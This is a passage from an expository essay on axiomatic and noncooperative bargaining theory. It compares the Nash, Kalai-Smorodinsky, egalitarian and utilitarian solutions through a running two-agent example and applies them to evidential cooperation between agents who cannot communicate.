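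Symmetry narrows the possible answers for A and B from an edge to one point on it. Nash justified the axiom by assuming that bargainers have equal skill, but A and B do not bargain, so the axiom would need some other justification.

### Axioms that replace independence

The Nash solution might still deserve special confidence if many unrelated arguments led to it. Nash derived it twice, once from axioms and once from a model of negotiation. He called the agreement between the two derivations "rather significant" because it indicated that the solution suited more situations than either derivation covered. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) reviews the research that followed, much of which looks for negotiating procedures that lead to known bargaining solutions.

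Some of the later routes are also axiomatic. In 1988 the economist Terje Lensberg replaced independence with an axiom called stability or consistency, which applies when the number of agents can vary. Suppose three agents settle on a division and one leaves with its agreed share. The axiom requires the solution to the smaller problem to give each of the other two the same share as before. The Nash solution satisfies this axiom because it maximises the product of the agents' utility gains, and if a · b · c is as large as possible, then a · b is as large as possible given c. A rule that maximises the sum of utilities satisfies it for the same reason, so Lensberg still needs scale invariance to exclude that rule. His theorem also keeps Pareto optimality and a version of symmetry.

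*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2025) proves that the Nash solution is the only bargaining solution that satisfies scale invariance and an axiom based on a "coco" (cooperative-competitive) decomposition. In its original form, this decomposition splits a two-person game into a part in which both players get the same payoff and a part in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Rachmilevitch defines a similar decomposition for bargaining solutions and bases the axiom on it.

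These theorems strengthen the case for (6, 3), because an agent who finds independence of irrelevant alternatives unconvincing may still have a reason to choose it. They give no such reason to an agent who rejects scale invariance, since both assume it.

### Noisy demands

Nash modelled negotiation as a demand game in which the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sketches a proof that every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches the Nash solution as this uncertainty shrinks.

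To see why, suppose that the chance of agreement is 1 while x + 2y is at most 12 and drops steeply to 0 as the total rises above 12. An agent gains by asking for 1% more if this lowers the chance of agreement by less than 1%. Near (10, 1), a 1% increase in A's demand would raise the total by 0.1, but a 1% increase in B's would raise it by only 0.02. So if A is content with its demand, B must want to increase its own. Both can be content only if a 1% increase by either would raise the total by the same amount, which means that x = 2y. Since the total has to be close to 12, the demands have to be close to (6, 3).

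This model comes closest to A and B's situation of all the models of negotiation that lead to the Nash solution. Neither player makes an offer or hears one, and real agents at a great distance would be unsure what the other could provide. But both players in the model have the same beliefs about which demands are compatible, whereas A and B would each know their own resources much better than the other's, so they would be unsure about different things. The game also needs what Nash called "a sort of umpire" to hold the players to their demands, and A and B don't have one.

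Nash's result also depends on how he introduced the noise. Duman and Trockel (2020) observe in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* that Nash and those who later tidied up his proof all assumed noise that treats the players symmetrically. They repeat the analysis with noise that affects the two players' payoffs differently, and prove that each weighted Nash solution is then stable under the noise that matches its weight and under no other. For α = 5/6, an excess that multiplies both players' expected payoffs by 0.9 in the symmetric version multiplies A's by about 0.94 and B's by about 0.73. A then behaves as if overreaching were less risky than B takes it to be, and the demands approach (10, 1). Nothing in the demand game itself favours one kind of noise over another. *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, by Anbarci, Rong and Roy, has a similar result for a game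 in which a possibly biased arbiter sometimes settles incompatible demands. The outcome approaches the Nash solution only if the arbiter is equally likely to be biased towards either player, and otherwise approaches a weighted one.

Another common complaint is that Nash tailored the noise to the game. Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, answers it with a more natural source of noise. A buyer and a seller submit prices through an intermediary, who reports each with a small random error. They trade in only one equilibrium, which approaches an even split of the surplus, the Nash solution, as the errors shrink. In others, both name prices so extreme that they never trade. The result supports the Nash solution less than it seems to, because both traders value money in proportion to its amount and face errors of the same size. This makes the problem symmetric,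 so any solution that respects symmetry and Pareto optimality would give the same split.

A small change to the players' options can overturn the result. In *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with noise*, Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme (2004) let each player either commit to a demand before learning the size of the surplus or wait until both can see it. When there is little uncertainty, this game has two strict equilibria, and in each one player takes almost everything. A player who expects the other to wait can safely claim nearly the whole surplus, and a player who expects such a claim does better to wait for what is left than to risk making an incompatible demand. The outcome is again close to the Nash solution if the players can commit only to making the first offer. A and B could not wait in this sense, because neither will ever see what the other has done, so a defender of the Nash solution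 might say that Nash's original game fits them better. But an agent using a model of noisy demands to predict B would still need to know that B had in mind a model without the option to wait.

### Alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a negotiation in which two people take turns making offers until one accepts. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected this procedure with the Nash solution. In one version, the players don't mind delay, but after each refusal there is some chance that the talks break down for good.

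Suppose that chance is 50%. In the running example, A will propose (8, 2) on its turn and B will propose (4, 4) on its own. If B refuses 2, it has a 50% chance of getting 4 on its next turn, which is worth exactly 2, so it may as well accept. If A refuses 4, it has a 50% chance of getting 8, which is worth exactly 4, so it may as well accept too. Either player would be refused if it asked for more, and has no reason to ask for less. This is the only equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat it would not carry out.

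The product of the gains is 16 at both proposals, because moving from A's proposal to B's halves A's utility and doubles B's. With a 10% chance of breakdown, the proposals are about (6.3, 2.8) and (5.7, 3.2), and the products are again equal. Two points on the edge with equal products must lie on opposite sides of the point where the product is largest. As the chance of breakdown approaches zero, both proposals converge to that point, which is (6, 3).

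Rubinstein's model gives a precise answer to a question that economists had long considered indeterminate, without an axiom of symmetry or independence. The procedure treats the players equally because a refusal is equally risky whoever makes it. In the version where the players are impatient instead, unequal impatience leads to a weighted Nash solution. If the numbers in our example measure what each agent would get from an immediate agreement, and A discounts the future at half B's rate, the proposals approach (8, 2).

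Other details matter too. In one case from the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, each round of delay costs each player a fixed amount. If the costs are small but unequal, the player with the lower cost gets everything or nearly everything. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and care very little about delay, any division can be an equilibrium. With three players who are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium even if the dollar is perfectly divisible. That last result is awkward for evidential cooperation, which would probably involve very many agents.

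A and B don't take turns making offers, and they face no threat of delay or breakdown. Binmore and colleagues assume a clear and unambiguous procedure for reaching agreement, but A and B have none. Perhaps they could imagine one. Treutlein suggests that bargaining theory may be relevant to ECL partly because ECL resembles acausal trade between agents who simulate each other. A could work out how a negotiation with B would go and do its part of the result, but B would have to imagine the same negotiation. If A imagines one in which both fear a breakdown equally, and B imagines one in which A is twice as patient, A will act on (6, 3) and B on (8, 2). Choosing which negotiation to imagine raises the same difficulty as choosing a division, because A and B would prefer different negotiations.

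### The probability of agreement

Bastianello and LiCalzi try to explain why anyone would multiply two utilities. They imagine a mediator who can propose an outcome but cannot impose it. Each party will accept only if the proposal reaches some private threshold, and the mediator wants the proposal that both are most likely to accept. If the thresholds are statistically independent, the chance that both accept is the product of their individual chances of accepting. They later extend the idea to bargaining without a mediator.

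In the running example, suppose A's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12, and B's anywhere between 0 and 4. A then accepts (x, y) with probability x/12, and B with probability y/4. If the thresholds are independent, both accept with probability xy/48, which reaches its maximum of 37.5% at (6, 3).

This gives the product an intuitive meaning, but the best proposal depends heavily on the probabilities. If A were harder to please, and accepted with probability (x/12)², the best proposal would be (8, 2). The shape of these curves depends on facts about the parties beyond their preferences.

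The assumption of independence is even more important here. If the thresholds rise and fall together, so that A is demanding exactly when B is, the chance that both accept is the smaller of their individual chances. The best proposal is then (7.2, 2.4), which each accepts with probability 60%. If instead A is demanding exactly when B is easy to please, the best proposal is (4, 4). Bastianello and LiCalzi treat independence as a special case, and derive the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions from the same framework. Agents who reason alike enough for evidential cooperation might well be demanding in the same circumstances, in which case the argument supports a solution other than Nash's.

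It is also an argument about what a mediator should do. A mediator cares only about whether the parties agree, while A cares about what it gets. A may therefore do better to aim for a less likely division, as the earlier choice between a 40% chance of (5, 3.5) and a 35% chance of (10, 1) showed.

### How independent are the routes?

Several arguments lead to the Nash solution, but they share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they were independent. Scale invariance is an axiom in the theorems of Nash, Lensberg and Rachmilevitch. Models of negotiation also imply it, because each player's behaviour depends only on that player's own preferences, and changing the unit of utility doesn't change those. Nearly all the arguments also treat the two sides alike in some way, through an axiom, equal noise or equal risks of breakdown. When theorists relax this symmetry in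 the models of negotiation, they get weighted solutions.

A procedure that doesn't depend on units and treats equal percentage changes in the two gains as equally important unsurprisingly leads to the product of the two gains. The noisy demand game and alternating offers both use this same calculation. In the noisy demand game, each player compares a percentage increase in its demand with a percentage drop in the chance of agreement. With alternating offers, each player gives up the same percentage of its gain to avoid the same risk.

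Some derivations of the Nash solution also influenced others directly. Serrano recounts how he and Vijay Krishna extended alternating offers to more than two people in 1996. They let anyone who accepted a proposal take their share and leave, an idea they got from Lensberg's axiom, and this made the equilibrium unique again. As with Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the Nash solution was known in advance, so the number of derivations partly reflects how many people were looking for them.

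Researchers have also found negotiation procedures that lead to other solutions. Serrano describes one by the economist Hervé Moulin, in which two players bid for the right to make a proposal. If the other player rejects the proposal, they get to make a final offer with a probability equal to the winning bid. If they don't get that chance, neither player gets anything. This procedure leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A trivial procedure works for any solution. If everyone names the outcome the solution recommends, they get that outcome, and otherwise they get something bad. Serrano concludes that such results teach us which kinds of negotiation lead to a solution, but is reluctant to call them its foundations and thinks the axioms deserve that name more.

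### What uniqueness means here

By Nash's theorem, any solution that satisfies these four axioms is the Nash solution, so every other solution violates at least one of them. An agent who is confident of the axioms can conclude that A and B should choose (6, 3), but an agent who is more confident of (8, 2) than of the axioms can just as validly conclude that an axiom is wrong.

The Nash solution is also unique as a rule for every bargaining problem, whereas A and B only need to pick the same point in one. The theorem picks out the Nash solution to that problem only for agents who think their choice must fit with the choices they would make in other problems, in the ways that scale invariance and independence require.

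The proof is still correct, and it makes A's task smaller. Instead of asking about infinitely many divisions one by one, A can ask whether B accepts four principles, describes their situation with the same feasible set, and expects A to do the same. If so, A can expect B to do its part of (6, 3), but A would have to answer that question from what it knows about B.

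## Which other divisions rest on defensible axioms?

An agent who doubts one of Nash's axioms can replace it with another that also sounds reasonable, and will usually get a different division. Economists began replacing the axioms in earnest in the mid-1970s, when, according to *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents* (2010), the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions seriously challenged the central role of Nash's solution.

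### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. An agent's best possible gain is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. In the running example, this is 12 for A and 4 for B. Solving x/12 = y/4 together with x + 2y = 12 gives (7.2, 2.4), so each agent gets 60% of its best possible gain.

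The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Fractions don't depend on units, so the solution is scale invariant. It is also Pareto optimal and symmetric. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not get less when the feasible set grows and the other agent's best possible payoff stays the same.

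To see why these axioms lead to (7.2, 2.4), we can divide A's utilities by 12 and B's by 4, so that each agent's best is 1 and the proposed solution becomes (0.6, 0.6). The smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require (0.6, 0.6) there. The actual feasible set contains this smaller one, and each agent's best is 1 in both, so by individual monotonicity each agent must get at least 0.6 in the actual set. The only feasible point that gives both that much is (0.6, 0.6).

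The case for monotonicity is easiest to see in an example where the Nash solution violates it. Suppose the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose (0.75, 0.75). Now replace the corner at (0.75, 0.75) with one at (1, 0.7). The new set contains all of the old one, and for any positive amount that A gets, B can now get more. If A gets 0.9, B could previously get at most 0.3 and can now get 0.73. But the product of the gains is largest at (1, 0.7), so the Nash solution chooses that point and B's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution chooses about (0.77, 0.77), which gives both agents more than before.

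Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, attributes this complaint about the Nash solution to Kalai and Smorodinsky. A defender of Nash can answer that B loses less than 7% so that A can gain 33%, and that the Nash product is meant to favour such exchanges.

The defender can also point to the running example. Without the cap on B's utility, B could get at most 6, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would be (6, 3). The cap removes only outcomes that give B more than 4. Nobody was going to choose those, and (6, 3) is still available, but the solution moves to (7.2, 2.4) and B loses a fifth of its gain. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the lost options, all of them good for B, were irrelevant. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the name "contraction independence" to "independence of irrelevant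 alternatives" because it does not prejudge that. Thomson adds that Nash himself had some misgivings about the axiom, and that Luce and Raiffa criticised it in 1957 because some contractions seem to favour a particular agent and so to call for an adjustment.

In the same pair of sets, lifting the cap only adds options, but it cuts A's payoff from 7.2 to 6. Individual monotonicity allows this because B's best possible payoff has changed.

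The main weakness of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is that it relies on each agent's best payoff. A's claim to 7.2 rests on the outcome (12, 0), which gives B no reason to cooperate. Someone who thinks unacceptable outcomes should carry no weight will find this arbitrary. Treutlein objects to the underlying idea of fairness, arguing that dividing gains equally makes sense only if the agents have a common currency that is worth the same to both. He also mentions that the solution is difficult to extend to more than two agents, which matters for evidential cooperation. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, found an extension that is the only one to satisfy a set of axioms. It first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, but deriving it requires a weakened form of independence as well as monotonicity.

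### Equal gains

Strong monotonicity requires that no agent lose when the feasible set grows, regardless of how anyone's best payoff changes. As Kıbrıs presents it, Kalai's (1977) theorem in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* is that the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality, and the requirement that adding a constant to an agent's utilities make no difference.

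The egalitarian solution gives both agents the same gain, and in the running example it chooses (4, 4). Symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and strong monotonicity together require this choice. In the square with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), symmetry and weak Pareto optimality require (4, 4). The actual feasible set contains this square, so by strong monotonicity each agent must get at least 4, and (4, 4) is the only feasible point that gives both of them that much.

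The equal-gains solution stays at (4, 4) if we lift the cap on B's utility. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so an agent who likes both independence and monotonicity can keep both, but gives up scale invariance. If we double the numbers that describe B's preferences, the equal-gains point becomes (6, 6), which is (6, 3) in the original units, so the change of units raises A's payoff from 4 to 6.

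Equal gains can also be wasteful. If B's utility were capped at 3, the solution would be (3, 3), even though (6, 3) would help A without hurting B. This is why the theorem uses only weak Pareto optimality, which rules out an outcome only if another is better for both agents. We could change the rule to raise A's utility as far as possible without lowering B's. But then raising the cap from 3 to 4 would move the outcome from (6, 3) to (4, 4), so A would lose when the set of feasible outcomes grew, which violates strong monotonicity.

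### Can strangers compare utilities?

Rachmilevitch's *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012) describes two views of the numbers in a bargaining problem. On the first view, they only represent each agent's preferences and can't be compared between agents. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions fit this view because they are scale invariant. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* notes that theorists usually take scale invariance to rule out comparisons between people. On the second view, the numbers measure something real on a common scale, such as willingness to pay. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions need a common scale.

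Suppose A and B agree to equalise gains but have not agreed on an exchange rate r, the number of units of A's utility that one unit of B's is worth. Their gains x and y are equal when x = ry. If r = 1 they choose (4, 4), if r = 2 they choose (6, 3), if r = 4 they choose (8, 2), and if r = 10 they choose (10, 1). Every division that benefits both agents equalises gains at some exchange rate. Kalai's proportional solutions are the rules that fix such a rate in advance. Agreeing to equalise gains therefore doesn't select a division until the agents also agree on r, and each has the same reason to favour an r that benefits it as it had to favour a division that benefits it.

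B's preferences don't fix the unit of B's utility, so A would need another fact about B to work out r. That fact could be how much of some resource B would give up for a gain, but A and B have no common currency, and an agent with plenty of energy or matter would give up more of it for the same benefit. It could instead be how strongly B feels about the outcome, but then A would need to know a good deal about B's mind and have a theory of how to measure feelings in minds unlike its own. If B's goals have nothing to do with its own experiences, there may be no such feelings to measure. Even if A found a suitable fact, it would still have to expect B to use the same one.

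One response is to respect fairness on every scale instead of choosing one. *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2011) considers two principles of fairness. One equalises the agents' gains, and the other equalises their losses, meaning how far each agent falls short of its best possible payoff. In the running example, equal gains gives (4, 4), while equal losses gives about (9.3, 1.3), where each agent falls short by about 2.7. A solution guarantees minimal equity if it always gives each agent at least the smaller of its payoffs under the two principles. Here that means at least 4 for A and about 1.3 for B, which allows (8, 2), (6, 3) and many other divisions.

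But for two agents, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant one that guarantees minimal equity. If we rescale the utilities so that each agent's best is 1, equal gains and equal losses both give (0.6, 0.6), so that is the only point minimal equity allows. Scale invariance then requires the corresponding point in the original units, (7.2, 2.4).

The argument for (7.2, 2.4) is not decisive, because a very similar one leads to the Nash solution. Rachmilevitch (2012) reports that if we replace equal losses with the largest total, so that each agent must get at least the smaller of its egalitarian and utilitarian payoffs, then only the Nash solution is both scale invariant and continuous, meaning that similar problems have similar solutions. In the running example, doubling B's numbers makes (6, 6) both the equal-gains point and one of the points with the largest total, and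 (6, 6) is (6, 3) in the original units. An agent deciding between (6, 3) and (7.2, 2.4) would therefore have to choose between two pairs of principles: equal gains with the largest total, or equal gains with equal losses. With three or more agents, no scale-invariant solution meets either guarantee.

It is also unclear who should accept these guarantees. Someone who thinks one scale is correct has no reason to demand fairness on all the others, and someone who thinks no scale is correct has no reason to care about equal gains. Rachmilevitch suggests reading scale invariance instead as a principle of justice relating problems faced by different people, which says that your share should not depend on how intensely the other person wants theirs. This makes the combination coherent, but a utilitarian would reject the principle.

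### The largest total

The utilitarian solution maximises x + y. Along the sloping edge this sum is 12 − y, so the solution is (12, 0), where B gains nothing by cooperating.

The best argument for adding utilities is a theorem that goes back to Harsanyi, which Oesterheld and Treutlein both apply to evidential cooperation. Suppose the agents want a single compromise utility function for all of them to maximise, and it must never rank option B above option A if no agent prefers B to A. The theorem shows that this function must be a weighted sum of the agents' own utilities.

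Treutlein also proves that if each agent contributes separately and the trade-offs they face are smooth, they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all use the same weights. In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource, and Bob has 5 and faces diminishing returns. If both weight Bob's utility twice as heavily as Alice's, each spends 2 units on Bob's goals, giving Alice a utility of 11 and Bob 4. If Alice instead weights their utilities equally and Bob weights his own three times as heavily as hers, she spends 0.5 units on his goals and he spends 4.5. Bob still gets 4, but Alice gets 10 instead of 11.

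These results support common weights, but not equal ones. Every Pareto-optimal division maximises some weighted sum, so an agent who favours the Nash solution can also accept Harsanyi's theorem. The division (6, 3), for example, maximises x + 2y. Harsanyi himself proposed equal weights, and one defence is that agents would choose them if they didn't yet know which agent they would be. Oesterheld replies that equal weights mean nothing until someone has chosen a scale for each utility function, and choosing the scales is the same task as choosing the weights.

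In the running example, the utilitarian solution is (12, 0) if a unit of B's utility is worth less than two of A's, and (4, 4) if it is worth more. At exactly two, every point on the sloping edge has the same total. The agents therefore don't need to know the exchange rate precisely unless it is close to two, where a slight disagreement would make them choose opposite ends of the edge.

A more serious objection is that the solution does not depend on the disagreement point, so it can leave an agent worse off than with no deal. Kıbrıs notes that this can be prevented by considering only outcomes that are at least as good as disagreement for everyone. Even then, B would get 0 in our example and so have no reason to take part.

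### Rescaling before adding

The relative utilitarian solution needs no outside information about the scale. It sets each agent's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best possible payoff, then maximises the sum. In the running example the sum is x/12 + y/4, which is 1 at (12, 0), 1.25 at (6, 3) and about 1.33 at (4, 4), so the solution is (4, 4). The egalitarian solution is also (4, 4), but for an unrelated reason.

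Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends this solution by arguing that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would be irrational for a group. When an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people, both solutions require a coin toss. But an arbitrator who maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of the two possible results. Since that average cannot be higher than both results, the arbitrator could be indifferent to tossing the coin but could never strictly prefer it.

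Peitler proposes the axiom that if a solution selects an outcome when the agents can't randomise, it must still select that outcome when they can. A second axiom requires that if two outcomes are optimal, any lottery between them is too. Together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry and a weak form of independence, these axioms single out the relative utilitarian solution. If we drop scale invariance and use the full independence axiom, we get the utilitarian solution instead.

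Many people would say that the coin toss's fairness is a good reason to prefer it. Peitler replies that much of its appeal comes from things the theory should set aside. People may enjoy being treated equally, but their utilities should already include that. A coin is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite. Peitler doubts that we would still give up rationality for the coin toss if an unbiased arbitrator tossed the coin in secret.

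The argument has less force for A and B. They can randomise, so their feasible set is already convex, and Peitler acknowledges that the axiom about randomising has no effect if we consider only convex sets. The axiom matters only to agents who want their rule to cover non-convex sets too. A and B might also deny that they should behave, as a pair, like a single rational agent. The usual arguments for maximising expected utility concern each agent's own preferences, and neither A nor B has to think that the pair has preferences too.

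Relative utilitarianism can also select a very lopsided division, or fail to select a single one. If B's cap were 5.9 instead of 4, the solution would be (0.2, 5.9), because the rescaled total there is about 1.02, compared with 1 at (12, 0). Without a cap, every point on the sloping edge would have a total of 1, and the solution would select all of them. Peitler accepts a similar result for two risk-neutral people dividing a dollar, where giving the whole dollar to either person is among the optimal choices. An arbitrator can break such a tie, but A and B would still have to settle on the same point without negotiating.

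Oesterheld considers a related compromise, which rescales each agent's utility to run from 0 at its worst possible outcome to 1 at its best. He rejects it because some agents might do better without a deal. For example, if a millionaire and a beggar gave their rescaled utilities equal weight, the millionaire would devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little in return. He thinks a compromise should give everyone the same expected gain. This also requires comparing utilities, but a mistake in the comparison would do less harm, since everyone would still gain something. He also mentions variance normalisation as a promising line of research. This method rescales utilities to have the same variance across the possible outcomes before adding them. Under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives each agent equal voting power.

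Treutlein argues against variance normalisation with an example in which two players have two actions each. The four possible outcomes are (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and the players get (0, 0) without a compromise. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the players' utilities have the same variance, so normalising does not change their relative weights. The method then chooses the outcome with the largest total, (−1, 3), which leaves the first player worse off than without a compromise.

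This result does not depend on the example having no outcome that benefits both players, which one might argue disqualifies it as a bargaining problem. If we add a fifth outcome at (0.1, 0.1), which is better for both than no deal, and treat all five as equally likely, the method still selects (−1, 3).

Variance normalisation also requires a probability distribution over outcomes, and the choice of distribution can change which division the method selects. In the running example, if every point in the feasible set is equally likely, A's utility has about 2.5 times the standard deviation of B's, and the method selects (4, 4). If we consider only the Pareto-optimal points, A's standard deviation is exactly twice B's, and every division on the edge ties.

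### Which axioms conflict

The table below adds a dictatorial rule, which gives A as much as possible while leaving B with its disagreement utility. The entries for the two utilitarian rules do not cover ties.

| Solution | Running example | Pareto optimal | Symmetric | Scale invariant | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
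| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7.2, 2.4) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | weakly | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | (12, 0) | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Relative utilitarian | (4, 4) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dictatorial | (12, 0) | weakly | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance lead to the Nash solution when combined with independence, and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when combined with individual monotonicity. These two solutions differ, so no solution can satisfy all five axioms.

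Even without independence, strong monotonicity conflicts with scale invariance if the solution must also be symmetric and weakly Pareto optimal. By Kalai's theorem, only the egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, and it is not scale invariant. The dictatorial rule satisfies both strong monotonicity and scale invariance, but it is not symmetric.

Giving up both independence and monotonicity leaves a great many solutions. Rachmilevitch describes a family of them due to the economist Joel Sobel. Let u and v be the fractions of their best possible gains that A and B get. Each member of the family maximises

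(½uᵃ + ½vᵃ)^(1/a)

for some number a no greater than 1. Setting a = 1 gives the relative utilitarian solution, letting a approach 0 gives the Nash solution, and letting a fall without limit gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Lower values of a give more importance to the agent with the smaller fraction. In the running example, a = 0.5 gives (4.8, 3.6) and a = −1 gives about (6.6, 2.7). As a varies, the family covers every division from (4, 4) to (7.2, 2.4), and all its members are symmetric, Pareto optimal and scale invariant, again setting ties aside.

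Theorists have proposed other rules, such as the equal-area rule that Kıbrıs describes. It chooses the Pareto-optimal point at which the set of outcomes A would prefer has the same area as the set B would prefer. That point is about (6.7, 2.7). The rule is scale invariant and satisfies its own monotonicity axiom.

### Could an agent be wrong to accept one of these axioms?

We can show that a principle is unreasonable, and not just unpopular, only if agents who follow it make a mistake by standards they already accept. A rule that can leave an agent worse off than no deal fails this test because, as Treutlein argues, a rational agent will not join a compromise it expects to lose from. This counts against variance normalisation and against utilitarianism without a lower limit. A rule that selects Pareto-suboptimal outcomes also fails. These requirements don't exclude any of the divisions in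 the table, although (12, 0) gives B no positive reason to cooperate.

The dispute between independence and monotonicity is harder to settle this way. Both axioms compare the agents' problem with one they don't face, so A and B can't lose by violating either axiom. A practical argument for monotonicity is that an agent who would lose from a new option has a reason to hide or destroy it. Under the Nash solution, B would prefer that the corner at (1, 0.7) did not exist. But under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A would want to keep the cap on B's utility. Only strong monotonicity removes all such incentives, and among symmetric, weakly Pareto-optimal rules it requires a common scale.

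Rejecting scale invariance is not a mistake either if, as its critics think, some facts could justify a common scale. The idea behind scale invariance, that a solution should ignore how we represent preferences, can also go too far. If we use only each agent's ranking of outcomes that are certain, and ignore its ranking of gambles, the solution must not change under any order-preserving transformation of an agent's utilities. Kıbrıs reports Lloyd Shapley's result that, for two agents, only dictatorial rules and the rule that always selects disagreement meet this requirement.

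Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, propose a way to call some outcomes unreasonable without choosing a single rule. They consider Pareto optimality and impartiality uncontroversial, where impartiality means that swapping the agents' payoffs does not make an outcome better or worse. Suppose the only ways to cooperate yield (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto optimal, but an impartial judge considers (15, 10) as good as (10, 15). Since (10, 15) is better than (1, 11) for both agents, no impartial standard could favour (1, 11). These conditions leave other cases open, such as a choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), where the utilitarian rule selects (4, 1), the egalitarian rule selects (2, 2), and the Nash solution is a fair coin toss between them.

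Swapping payoffs makes sense only if both agents' payoffs are on a common scale. If we multiply the second agent's numbers by 100, the options become (15, 1000) and (1, 1100), and swapping the payoffs in the first no longer makes it better than the second for both agents. In the running example, the test excludes none of the Pareto-optimal divisions in the original units. If A and B instead measure gains as fractions of their best, it excludes (10, 1), which gives them 83% and 25%, because swapping the payoffs in (4, 4) gives them 100% and 33%. It also excludes (8, 2), which gives them 67% and 50%, because swapping the payoffs in (6, 3) gives them 75% and 50%. But (7.2, 2.4), (6, 3), (5, 3.5) and (4, 4) all pass.

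## Does symmetry between the agents fix the division?

Five of the six rules in the table satisfy the symmetry axiom. An agent could reject that axiom like any other, but some theorists think it follows from the agents' situation, so that no rational agent could reject it. They argue that nothing relevant distinguishes A from B, since both are fully rational and know the same things about their problem. Any reason for A to get more than B is therefore equally a reason for B to get more than A, so the reasons cancel out and A and B should get the same.

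### Where the argument works

Suppose two agents must each choose option 1 or option 2 without communicating. If both choose option 1 they get (3, 2), if both choose option 2 they get (2, 3), and if they choose differently they get nothing. Stastny and colleagues use this game, a version of Bach or Stravinsky, to explain why symmetric problems are easier than others. Any reason for (3, 2) also supports (2, 3) once the agents' roles are swapped. But if both agents can see the same fair coin, they can use it to pick the option, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5.

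The egalitarian and Nash rules favour the coin, but the utilitarian rule only permits it, because the two payoffs add up to 5 whichever option the agents choose. So Stastny and colleagues' claim that every impartial rule recommends the coin is slightly too strong.

Agents who are far apart may have no such coin. Treutlein points out that agents who randomise separately get independent results unless they have a device that is correlated across their parts of the universe. If each agent in this game tosses a private coin, they match only half the time and each expects 1.25. If both choose option 1, even the less favoured agent gets 2. Both agents therefore do better under either unequal outcome than under the equal treatment they can achieve without a shared coin. Private coins were good enough in the earlier case because each agent's contribution counted whatever the other did, but here a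 mismatch leaves both with nothing.

The agents could replace the coin with a calculation, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is odd. But both would have to think of that digit and let "odd" stand for the same option. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) formalize this kind of difficulty. They call the information that lets players tell strategies apart a "frame". A focal point has to respect any symmetries the frame leaves, and the players select it by a "meta-norm", a general rule that isn't specific to the game. On this account, symmetry limits the candidates, but the agents still need to share a meta-norm.

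Even agents who agree on equal shares may not know which actions to take to reach them. In an example from Treutlein, each agent chooses a pair of numbers that sum to 1 and adds them to the two agents' utilities. Without a deal both get 0, and the Nash solution gives both 1. Many pairs of actions achieve this. For example, each agent could add 2 to its own utility and subtract 1 from the other's. But if the first agent does this while the second adds 0.5 to each utility, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5, and the second agent is worse off than without a deal. Symmetry helps here, since adding 0.5 to each utility is the obvious choice for both. Treutlein also doubts that such cases would arise often in practice.

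### Where it stops

If the payoffs are instead (4, 1) for option 1 and (2, 2) for option 2, the utilitarian rule selects option 1 and the egalitarian rule selects option 2. If the agents choose option 1 with probability q and option 2 otherwise, their expected payoffs are (2 + 2q, 2 − q). The product of these payoffs is largest when q is 1/2, so the Nash rule selects an even lottery, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5).

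That lottery also needs a shared coin. With private coins, the agents' expected payoffs would be only (1.5, 0.75), and both would prefer either fixed option.

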